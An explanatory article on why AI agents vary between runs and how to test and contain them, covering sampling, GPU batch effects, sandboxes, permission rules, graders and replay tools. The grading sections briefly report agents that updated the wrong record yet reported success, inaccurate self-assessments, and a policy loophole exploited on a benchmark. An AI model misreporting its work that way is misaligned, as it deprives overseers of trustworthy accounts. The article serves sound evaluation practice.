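# Testing and containing non-deterministic AI agents: measured success rates, sandboxes and permission rules

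## What a software test assumes, and how an AI agent breaks the assumption

An AI agent consists of a language model and ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, carrying out the actions the model asks for, such as reading a file, searching a database or paying a customer. Companies use agents to write code, answer support requests and handle claims, where a wrong action can cost money or destroy data. Most software testing methods were developed for deterministic programs, which give the same output every time for the same input and starting state. An agent can act differently each time it receives the same request, and it will receive requests that nobody thought to test. People who deploy agents therefore rely on both measuring how often an agent gets things right and limiting the damage when it doesn't.

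### A test of a refund function

Take a shop that refunds the full price of a faulty item if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery. In a conventional program the rule is a few lines of Python, and so is its test:

```python
def refund_due(price, days_since_delivery):
    if days_since_delivery <= 30:
        return price
    return 0

def test_refund_within_30_days():
    assert refund_due(40, 12) == 40
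```

A unit test checks one small piece of a program. It runs a function once on a fixed input, such as a $40 item 12 days after delivery, and compares the result with the one expected output. Developers rerun such tests automatically after every change to catch regressions, which are drops in quality on something that used to work.

A single test run is conclusive only if three assumptions hold. One is that repeating the run gives the same result. If the function returns 40 today, it will return 40 tomorrow, so running the test a hundred times would add no information. Ziftci and Cavalcanti, both of Google, call it a key assumption of regression testing that a test either always passes or always fails unless the code or its configuration changes.

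The test also assumes that someone can write down the correct answer beforehand. That is easy here, because the shop's policy sets the answer at 40.

Finally, the developer assumes that inputs between the tested cases behave like their neighbours, so there is no need to test every day from 0 to 30. A pass on day 12 is good evidence about days 11 and 13, because anyone reading the code can see that all three take the same branch. Adding tests for days 30 and 31, on either side of the only boundary, leaves little else to check.

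### How a language model chooses its words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and software called the decoder picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

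*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one such step with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model scores "cat" at 2.0, "ball" at 1.0 and "car" at 0.1. The probability of each word is then

p(word) = exp(score / T) / (sum of exp(score / T) over all the words)

where T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. For these scores the formula gives:

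| Temperature | cat | ball | car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

(The paper rounds the 0.86 up to about 0.90.) At a temperature of 1, the model continues with something other than "cat" about one time in three. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Temperature affects only how the decoder uses the probabilities. As *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, it does not change the model's knowledge.

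On many current models, developers can't set the temperature to zero to make results repeatable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave the temperature out of their requests, and some values produce an error. Where developers can set it to zero, results still aren't fully deterministic because of small numerical differences in how servers run the model, as Pozo Ramos notes in *temperature*.

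### From text to tool calls

On its own, a model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into actions. It sends the model instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as `issue_refund(order=1042, amount=40)`. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call or the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

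*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how randomness travels through this loop. The random draw happens while the model generates text. It starts to matter when the harness parses that text into an action, because the action changes what the model sees in the next round, and every later token depends on what it sees. Live databases, clocks and customers' replies can add further variation.

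### One request, two runs

Suppose the shop replaces its refund program with an agent that has tools to look up orders, issue refunds and email customers. The refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day under the same 30-day policy.

A customer writes that the lamp in order 1042 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The order, delivered 12 days ago, contains a $40 lamp and a $15 box of bulbs. The correct refund is $40.

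In one run, the agent looks up the order and the harness returns the two items. The model writes a line of reasoning, "Refund the lamp", and then a call to issue a $40 refund. The harness makes the payment, and the agent emails the customer to confirm it.

Another run is identical up to "Refund the". Suppose the model gives "lamp" a probability of 0.98 and "order" a probability of 0.02, and this time "order" is drawn. The most likely continuation of "Refund the order" is a refund of $55, the total for both items, and the harness pays it. The email that follows is polite and well written, but it is wrong. The code, the instructions and the order were the same in both runs.

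If each of the day's 1,000 requests carried a 2 percent chance of a wrong refund, the shop would make about 20 wrong refunds a day, but a test that ran the agent once would still pass 98 times out of 100. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on regression testing for agents, notes that a single success or failure may be due to chance.

The probabilities in this example are invented, but researchers have measured the same effect in real agents. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 office tasks, 10 times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the model's side. Across runs of the same task, the sequence of tools called had a mean similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments, which are the details filled in for each tool, were less consistent, at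 0.69. Fewer than 5 percent of the final replies matched word for word.

Yagubyan found that differences in arguments did not predict failure and concluded that they are benign. That seems reasonable for the tasks in the study, where the differences were largely in search phrases, date formats and the wording of messages. The conclusion probably doesn't apply to refunds. The two runs above call the same tools in the same order, and the only error is in one argument, the amount.

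*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models on 100 tasks, with 10 runs each, and found that tasks with more steps also produced more distinct sequences of actions. Agreement between runs of Meta's Llama fell from 38 percent at the first step to 13 percent by the third. Agreement between runs of Anthropic's Claude was still 74 percent at the second step, so the size of the problem depends a good deal on the model.

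Newer models still give inconsistent results from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, running every task five times. One of their two sets of tasks was τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. Even with the temperature set to zero on the models that allow it, agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. The most recent models broke the simulated business's rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common of the remaining violations.

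### Three problems under one name

People often use "non-deterministic" to describe three problems with agents, each of which breaks one assumption behind the unit test: variation between runs, the lack of a single correct answer, and unpredictability on new inputs. Only variation between runs is non-determinism in the strict sense.

An AI agent can, in principle, be made to run without any variation. A computer's random draws come from a formula with a starting state. Hydari and Iqbal show that if someone fixes that state, along with the model, its input, the decoding settings and the numerical details of the hardware, each output becomes a deterministic function of its inputs. The refund agent would then handle the cracked lamp the same way every time.

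Even if the agent sent the same email on every run, the tester would still have no single correct answer to compare it with. Thousands of different emails would be acceptable, and so might a different action, such as asking for a photo of the lamp before paying. Software engineers use the term "test oracle problem" for the difficulty of deciding whether a result is correct. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) rightly lists this problem separately from non-determinism. But it then confuses the two by explaining the oracle problem partly through the fact that the same query can produce different acceptable responses on different runs.

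Writing down correct answers is hard even for specialists. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Some had wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions, so an agent could do the right thing and still be marked as failing.

Even a perfectly repeatable agent would be unpredictable on new inputs. The next customer may write that the lamp "turned up in two pieces", or may have an order with 14 items in it. Running the cracked-lamp request a thousand times would give the shop a very good estimate for that request, but little information about the one with 14 items. A reader of `refund_due` can find the line where the behaviour changes, but a language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can point to the boundary between the requests it handles well and the ones it doesn't. When Rabanser and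 colleagues reworded each task's instructions in five ways without changing the meaning, many models were sensitive to the wording, though the latest ones did somewhat better. Oddly, most models coped well with technical trouble, such as tools that returned errors.

### Flaky tests and stand-ins

Ordinary software isn't perfectly repeatable either. Programs read clocks, wait for networks, draw random numbers and do several things at once in an order that changes from run to run. Engineers call a test flaky if it passes on one run and fails on another with no change to the code. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) lists ten common causes, including time, randomness, network communication and dependence on the order in which tests run.

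Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that almost 16 percent of Google's tests were flaky to some degree, and that flaky tests were involved in about 84 percent of the cases where a passing test started to fail. With so many false alarms, developers sometimes dismissed a failure that turned out to be real. Google let developers mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. This rule would work badly for the refund agent. With a 2 percent chance of a wrong refund, three failures in a row would happen only about 8 times in a million, so the test would almost always pass while the shop kept losing money every day.

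The better remedy is to replace the part that varies with a fixed stand-in, which engineers call a test double. Suppose the refund function calculated the number of days using today's date from the computer's clock. A test written in March would start to fail in April. So the developer gives the function a fake clock that always shows 14 March, which makes the test repeatable. A fake database with three known orders, or a fake source of random numbers that always returns 7, works the same way.

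Using a fake clock works because the developer is testing the refund rule, which the fake clock doesn't change. The AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism* explains that the varying parts of ordinary software are usually at the edges of the application, whereas developers put a generative model at its centre.

A developer can test the refund agent by replacing the model with a stand-in that always returns `issue_refund(order=1042, amount=40)`. The test will then pass every time, and it will usefully check that the harness reads the tool call properly and pays only once. But it can't check whether the agent would choose $40 or $55, because the model made that choice and is no longer in the test. Stand-ins are still valuable for the parts around the model. Yagubyan's simulated tools were stand-ins of this kind, and the runs still differed.

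Netflix faced a similar difficulty around 2008, according to Adrian Cockcroft, whom the AI Alliance quotes. Every customer saw different recommendations from a catalogue that kept changing, so its engineers had to invent new ways of testing. A mistake by the refund agent is more serious than a bad film recommendation, because the agent pays out money.

### Sandboxes and permission rules

No set of tests covers every run and every request, so developers also limit what an agent can do, whatever tokens the model produces. A sandbox limits the files, network and processes an agent can reach, and the operating system or a virtual machine (a simulated computer) enforces those limits. The refund agent's sandbox might allow connections only to the order database, the payment service and the email server.

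A permission rule, which ordinary code checks before a tool call runs, allows the call, refuses it or sends it for approval. A rule that requires approval for refunds above $50 would have stopped the $55 payment, but it would allow a wrong refund of $45.

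## Removing the variation that can be removed

If the refund agent passes a test on Monday and fails it on Tuesday, the cause could be the agent's instructions, the model's server or a leftover entry in the test database. Removing avoidable variation makes the cause much easier to find. The variation comes from the random draw of tokens, the arithmetic on the server, the environment the agent works in, and unannounced updates to the model or harness. The shop can fix some of these itself, but the company that runs the model controls others.

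### The random draw

Whoever runs the model can remove the variation caused by random draws without slowing the model down. They can use greedy decoding or fix the seed, which is the starting state of the random number generator. A company has this control if it runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. A company that rents a model can use only the settings the provider offers.

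Khatchadourian (2026) warns in *Replayable Financial Agents*, a guide to rerunning agents that handle financial data, that setting a seed doesn't guarantee that a remote service will return the same output each time. It's also easy to log the wrong settings. The logs from Khatchadourian's own experiments listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests never set a temperature.

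Developers shouldn't turn off random sampling only for the test. If the live agent samples at a temperature of 1, a test at 0 measures a different system. Rabanser and colleagues tested at 0 and acknowledge that this may overestimate the reliability of agents that are most accurate at a higher temperature.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

Without a random draw, the same scores always produce the same text, but the scores change slightly from one run to the next because computers round numbers.

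Many language models use a 16-bit number format called BF16. Just above 1, the next number it can represent is 1.0078125. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, use this format to add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

- Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the computer rounds it up to 1.0078.
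- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

To score a token, a model adds up many long lists of numbers like these. The order of addition depends on how the graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, divides the work among its cores.

A common explanation for the changing order is that the cores finish at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that this is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time. The variation arises in a less obvious way:

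1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, because this is much faster than handling them one at a time.
2. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
3. The software divides the sums among the cores in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so it may split each long sum into pieces and combine them at the end.
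4. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding and so the scores.
5. If two tokens are nearly tied, the small change can put the other one ahead. Every later token then follows from a different text.

The refund agent's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server at that moment. The server is deterministic in that an identical batch of requests gives identical results, but no customer controls which other requests are in the batch.

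Near-ties between tokens are common enough for this to matter. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75 and 43.91 percent in one run, but 46.64 and 46.65 percent in another, so the most likely token changed. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.6 million token choices by three small models. In about 1 percent of them, the most likely token was at most about 10 percent more likely than the second. At that rate, a reply of several hundred tokens will usually contain a few such choices.

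On some machines, batch size isn't the only cause of variation. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a single prompt repeatedly on an Nvidia H100 GPU with nothing else in the batch, and got different texts. At one step a score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, enough to reverse the order of two tokens. The variation stopped when they switched off one of Nvidia's software components.

### A thousand answers to one question

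Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses, including the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. The responses first differed at token 103, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

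The researchers then replaced the server's kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, with batch-invariant ones. These add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Both birthplaces are correct, so that difference was harmless. Differences matter more when the text is a tool call. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests from a tool-calling benchmark, and 2 produced a different call when only the other requests in the batch changed. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the load on the server altered one model's text on 790 of 1,319 school-level maths problems and its final answer on 33. The model's accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent, so the changes in load made some answers right and others wrong in nearly equal numbers.

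### What a deterministic server costs

Only the server's operator can make this fix, and it slows the server down. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a smaller model produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds with the default settings of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and some tuning reduced this to 42 seconds.

vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode of its own, which an operator turns on with a single setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the page that documents it, still described it as a beta feature in November 2026. It supports many GPUs from Nvidia and AMD and some Intel chips, and its developers have checked it on dozens of open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It also works with random sampling, as long as the request includes a seed.

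The built-in deterministic modes are still slow. Xin and colleagues found that those in vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes the few choices that depend on the batch. Qi and colleagues instead fix the shape of the batch, and their system ran about 2.2 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode. If methods like these reach ordinary servers, the slowdown from determinism could fall to a few percent.

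For now, making one request deterministic can also slow down others that don't need it. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests, only one of which needed a deterministic answer. Running the whole batch through the slower kernels cut the server's output by 56 percent. The paper suggests that this may be why operators mostly keep deterministic modes for debugging. A company that rents its model can't turn on such a mode itself, and its provider has little reason to.

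### Different chips and number formats

Even a batch-invariant server gives repeatable output only on the same setup. To measure how much the hardware matters, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, NeurIPS 2025). The table gives the standard deviation across the setups on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

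| Model | Reasoning model? | Accuracy, 16-bit (points) | Accuracy, 32-bit (points) | Length of answer, 16-bit (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | yes | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | yes | 4.60 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | no | 1.71 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no | 1.92 | 0 | 119 |

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, so a rounding difference has many more chances to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and each change can affect more of the text that follows. The 9-point figure is partly due to the test having only 30 problems, which makes each one worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point. But its texts still differed between setups on over 90 percent of those problems in the 16-bit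 format, compared with 2.2 percent in the 32-bit format.

Using 32-bit numbers throughout doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues reduced the memory by 34 percent with LayerCast, a method that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. Extra precision makes near-ties less likely to flip, but it doesn't fix the order of addition. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order for most of the model's calculations, so that three types of GPU would add in the same way. Without this change, the GPUs produced different texts for between 31 and 100 percent of problems, depending on the model and the test. With it, the texts matched on every problem in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and on all but one problem in the other.

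Few companies that deploy agents need to use 32-bit numbers. Yuan and colleagues recommend them only to people who can do just a single run, and advise everyone else to sample many runs and report the average with error bars.

### The agent's environment

Developers have much more control over the environment, and most of the work there is simple. Suppose the agent refunds the cracked lamp in order 1042 during one test run. If the next run uses the same database, the agent will see that the shop has already paid and correctly refuse to pay again, but the grader will record a failure. Each run should therefore start with a fresh copy of the database, an empty mailbox and no notes from earlier runs.

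The agent also needs a fake clock, for the same reason the refund function did. Dates can get into a prompt without the developer noticing. For example, the standard template for Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the model's instructions. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, the date change alone produced differences on up to 37.6 percent of prompts, and they could easily have blamed the GPUs.

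Memory and processing power also affect the results, especially for agents that write and run code. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. The engineers tried six settings, from strict limits at those amounts to no limits, and kept everything else the same. From the strictest setting to no limits, the share of runs that crashed for technical reasons fell from 5.8 percent to 0.5 percent, and the agent's score rose by 6 percentage points.

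The crashes explain only part of the increase. Up to about three times the recommended resources, crashes became rarer but the score hardly changed, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the score rose faster than the crashes fell. The extra resources made the tasks easier, because the agent could install large software packages and run tests that need a lot of memory. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each run 10 times.

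Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and setting a separate, higher limit at which the system stops the run, so that a brief spike in memory use doesn't end it. It also advises distrusting gaps of less than 3 points between published scores unless the setups are known to match. Its engineers also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly at busy times, but they didn't measure this. A team comparing two versions of an agent can guard against this variation by alternating between them instead of testing one in the morning and the other at night.

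### Updates to the model and the harness

Providers often offer a model under a general name, which they can switch to a newer version, and under a fixed name that always refers to one version. Developers who use the fixed name are "pinning" the version. Pinning takes no extra work until the provider retires that version, when developers must move to another and repeat their tests. Even with a pinned version, the provider's servers may use different chips or software from one week to the next.

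The shop owns the harness, so it can keep it completely fixed. Khatchadourian's list of what to hold fixed includes the instructions, the tool definitions, the stopping rule, and the parser, which is the code that extracts a decision from the model's text. Developers tend to forget the parser. In Khatchadourian's experiments, if the parser couldn't find a valid decision, the harness filled in a default such as "quarantine" and logged it the same way as a real decision, so an agent that produced gibberish every time would have looked perfectly consistent.

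### Recording and replaying a run

Even with all these measures, rerunning an agent may not reproduce a rare failure. The developer can instead record everything that passes between the model, the harness and the tools, then replay it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that stores the input and output of each model call, tool call and decision about what to do next. When the tool replays all of them, the run repeats exactly without calling the model, so a company can afford to repeat it after every code change.

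It is more useful to replay part of the run and execute the rest with new code. In one of the six incidents that Chawla and Koul recreated, the model took the refund amount from the order number, such as $1,042 for order 1042. The fix was to cap refunds in the refund tool's code. To test it, the developer replays the model's faulty call and lets the new refund tool process it. Replaying the tool's old response as well would be useless, because the wrong refund would appear to go through whether or not the new code worked. In all six incidents, a test that also replayed the old tool response failed the corrected code.

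Such a test covers only the recorded request. Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools, and their tests detected 51. No test built from the same recordings could have detected 110 of the others, because those alterations did not change how the tools handled the recorded input. For example, a cap set at the wrong amount could still block a $1,042 refund.

Conversely, a developer can give a live model recorded tool results. This shows how much the agent's behavior varies when the tool results stay the same. But the live model may make a call that isn't in the recording. If the agent looked up order 1042 by its number in the recorded run but searches by the customer's email address in the new one, there is no saved result to return. Khatchadourian recommends deciding in advance how to handle such calls. A small simulated database is usually better than a list of saved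 results because it can handle either query.

A developer who compares only final decisions can miss differences in the agent's actions. In one of Khatchadourian's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 faulty financial records three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84 percent of the records, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26 percent. For a record with a negative price, the decision was "quarantine" every time, but only one of the three runs also called the tool that alerts a person.

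### Would determinism bring back ordinary testing?

If the shop paid for a fully deterministic agent, debugging would be much easier. When a customer complained about a $55 refund, a developer could reproduce it exactly, change one instruction and run the agent again, knowing that any difference came from the change.

Removing variation might also remove some errors. In the cracked-lamp example, where "lamp" had a probability of 0.98, an agent that always takes the most probable token would refund $40 every time. But another customer's wording might raise the probability of "order" to 0.51, and then the agent would refund the wrong amount every time. Instead of having a small chance of failing on many requests, a deterministic agent is certain to fail on some of them, and the shop doesn't know which ones. In Xin and colleagues' maths test, the deterministic modes were about as accurate as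 the standard ones.

How much wording matters depends on the model and the task. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two small models lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on reworded science questions. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on requests that needed a single tool call, and found that typos and rewording reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent. An earlier study it cites found a drop of 13 to 19 percent after rewording requests and changing the set of tools. Many of the errors in that study were wrong values in the tool call, the same kind of mistake as refunding $55 instead of $40. In *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests whether models will cause harm to reach a business goal, rewording the goal moved scores by about 5 points at most and had almost no effect on how well GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet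 4 avoided harm.

So good recent models seem to cope fairly well with rewording, on average. But averages can hide changes in individual cases, just as server load changed 33 answers in the maths test while accuracy barely moved. Most of these measurements also involve a single reply, and *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that an agent's misreading of an instruction can carry over into its later actions. At 1,000 requests a day, a drop of even 1 percentage point in the success rate would mean 10 more mishandled requests daily.

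The shop would learn far more from 100 differently worded requests on a server whose outputs vary than from 100 identical ones on a deterministic server. It should still start each run from a clean state, pin its versions and record its runs, because these steps take little effort and make failures much easier to investigate. Paying extra for a deterministic server is harder to justify, unless the shop already runs its own model and has a failure it can't reproduce any other way.

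## Replacing one pass or fail with a measured success rate

Even with a clean database and a pinned model, the refund agent will vary from run to run, so the shop has to run it many times and calculate its success rate, which is the number of successful runs divided by the total number of runs. To measure this rate well, the shop needs enough runs of enough different requests, and an accurate grader (the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded).

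### Code, models and people as graders

For the cracked lamp, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare the shop's database before and after the run:

```python
def lamp_refund_succeeded(before, after):
    new_refunds = after.refunds[len(before.refunds):]
    return (new_refunds == [(1042, 40)]
            and after.customers == before.customers)
```

The function passes a run only if there is exactly one new refund, of $40 on order 1042, and no changes to customer records. It costs almost nothing to run and always returns the same result for the same data. But it can't be used to judge whether the agent's email was clear or rude.

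A second language model can judge the email. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example of grading a refund request with both code and a model. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and that a refund of no more than $100 went through. A model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the shop's actual policy. Anthropic suggests judging each quality in a separate model call and letting the model answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

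Model graders cost more than code and can give different verdicts on the same email. *AgentAssay* treats the agent and its model grader as a single random process, so the measured rate reflects the errors of both. Human experts are the most trusted judges, but they are slow and expensive, so companies mostly use them to check a sample of a model grader's verdicts.

Small grading errors matter a lot when the agent rarely fails. Suppose the agent gets 980 of 1,000 runs right, and the grader wrongly rejects 3 percent of the good runs and misses half of the bad ones. The grader will report about 39 failures, of which about 29 are false alarms, and miss 10 real ones. The shop should therefore use code to check anything involving money and use model graders for things like tone.

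The developer must also decide how to combine the checks into a grade. Anthropic recommends partial credit, because an agent that identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit is useful for improving the agent. All-or-nothing grading is more accurate for deciding whether to deploy it, because a friendly email doesn't make up for refunding the wrong amount.

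### Checking the result instead of the steps

A developer might record one good run and require every later run to make the same tool calls in the same order. Such a test would reject an agent that looked up the customer before the order, or read the policy twice. Anthropic found these tests too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't think of. A check on the final state of the database accepts any sequence of tool calls that produces the correct refund.

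*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used this approach for the customer service simulation that Rabanser and colleagues later ran. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, the customer will take whichever saves more money. A run succeeds only if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages include the two amounts the customer wanted to know, $54.04 and $41.64.

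This kind of grader also catches failures that look like successes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 business tasks, including refunds, bookings and insurance claims, and checked each run for missing, wrong and extra changes to the data. Many of the failed runs ended normally after successful tool calls. In some, the agent updated the wrong record and reported that the job was done. A grader that checked only the reply, or only whether the tool calls were valid, would have missed many of these failures.

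A check of the final database state can pass an agent that failed. If a customer asks for a refund too late, 45 days after delivery, the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged, but the database is also unchanged if the agent crashes. An early version of τ-bench's grading counted empty responses as successes. When the right result is a refusal, the grader should also require a message that explains it.

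The answer key can also be too narrow. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the solution better for the user and the failing grade wrong, but the airline might disagree. Whoever writes the grader has to decide whether the agent may use loopholes and tell the agent.

### When the steps matter

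Some of the shop's rules are about how the agent reaches a result. If it must verify a customer's identity before paying, a run that skips this step can leave the same database as one that doesn't. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in their own benchmark can break the rules by returning an item without the customer's confirmation and still pass. Reading another customer's address also leaves the orders and refunds unchanged. Huo and colleagues point out that many failures are visible only in the record of an agent's steps. Developers often read these records while debugging, but they rarely turn what they find into automatic checks.

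The shop can add checks on the steps without prescribing the whole sequence. For example, it might require an identity check at some point before any refund and forbid opening other customers' records. The agent can do everything else in any order. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that manage customer records, combines both approaches. A run succeeds only if the actions, their arguments, the final data and the reply are all correct, and the agent followed any required order and did nothing forbidden.

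GitHub's *Validating agentic behavior when “correct” isn’t deterministic*, published in May 2026, tries to learn the necessary steps automatically. GitHub's agent tests software by clicking through it as a person would. If a slow network makes a loading screen appear, the agent waits and finishes the job, but a test based on a recording fails because the screens no longer match. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, describe the alternative in detail:

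1. Developers collect 2 to 10 successful runs, each a series of screenshots and actions.
2. A program merges the runs into one graph, joining screenshots that show the same state. Image comparison settles the clear cases and a language model the doubtful ones. A different time on the clock doesn't matter, for example, but a new error message does.
3. The program finds the states that every successful path passes through, which compiler engineers call dominators. A loading screen that appears in only some runs is optional.
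4. A new run passes if it reaches all the essential states in the right order and ends in the right final state. Extra steps in between don't count against it.

This method is risky for payments because it tolerates extra steps. A run that looked up the order, paid $40, paid another $40 and emailed the customer would contain every essential state in the right order. GitHub leaves learning what an agent must not do to future work. The method also depends on the examples. If all three recorded runs happened to include a loading screen, the program would treat it as essential.

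In GitHub's experiment, the method used three recorded runs and then judged all 25 new runs correctly. The agent's own reports of success or failure were right 82.2 percent of the time, though that figure can't be a share of the same 25 runs, since 20 correct would be 80 percent and 21 would be 84. All the runs involved one code editor extension, and the simulated bug was that the extension was missing. The test is narrow, but it supports the advice not to let an agent grade itself.

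Agents can also be underconfident. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents after each task how confident they were. The agents succeeded in 93 percent of runs but reported an average confidence of 32 percent, and their confidence was no better than guessing at predicting which runs had succeeded.

### Tests that don't need the right answer

Writing an answer key for thousands of orders would take too long, so software engineers sometimes test relationships that must hold whatever the correct answer is.

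A property-based test states a rule for a whole class of inputs, and a program generates inputs to try to break it. For the refund agent, the rule could be that the refunds on an order never total more than the customer paid. The program creates hundreds of orders with different prices, delivery dates and numbers of items, and runs the agent on each. This would catch the agent that took its refund amount from the order number and tried to pay $1,042. It would miss the $55 refund for the cracked lamp, because the customer paid $55 for the whole order.

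A metamorphic test can catch that error. It changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then compares the two results. Here, the developer raises the price of the box of bulbs in order 1042 from $15 to $25 and repeats the request. Only the lamp is broken, so the refund shouldn't change. An agent that refunds whole orders will pay $55 the first time and $65 the second. The difference exposes the mistake, even though the test doesn't include the correct answer of $40.

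One comparison isn't enough to test an agent. If the agent refunds the whole order in 2 percent of runs, a single pair of runs will show a difference only about 4 percent of the time. The developer has to repeat the pair many times, or try many different orders, and report how often the relationship holds. Both kinds of test can also miss consistent errors. For example, an agent that never refunds anything would satisfy both the rule about the maximum refund and the rule about the bulbs.

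### How Opus 4.5 went from 42 to 95 percent

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent on the benchmark's hardest level. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tried another harness and found errors in the grading, and within days the score had reached 95 percent with the same model. The benchmark's maintainers break down the increase in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

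| Harness | Grading | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CORE-Agent, the maintainers' own | original | 42% |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's | original | 78% |
| Claude Code | 8 tasks regraded, 1 removed | 95% |

About two-thirds of the gain came from the harness. The maintainers weren't sure why. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with CORE-Agent than with Claude Code. A success rate therefore applies to a particular model in a particular harness, and the shop should test the combination it plans to deploy.

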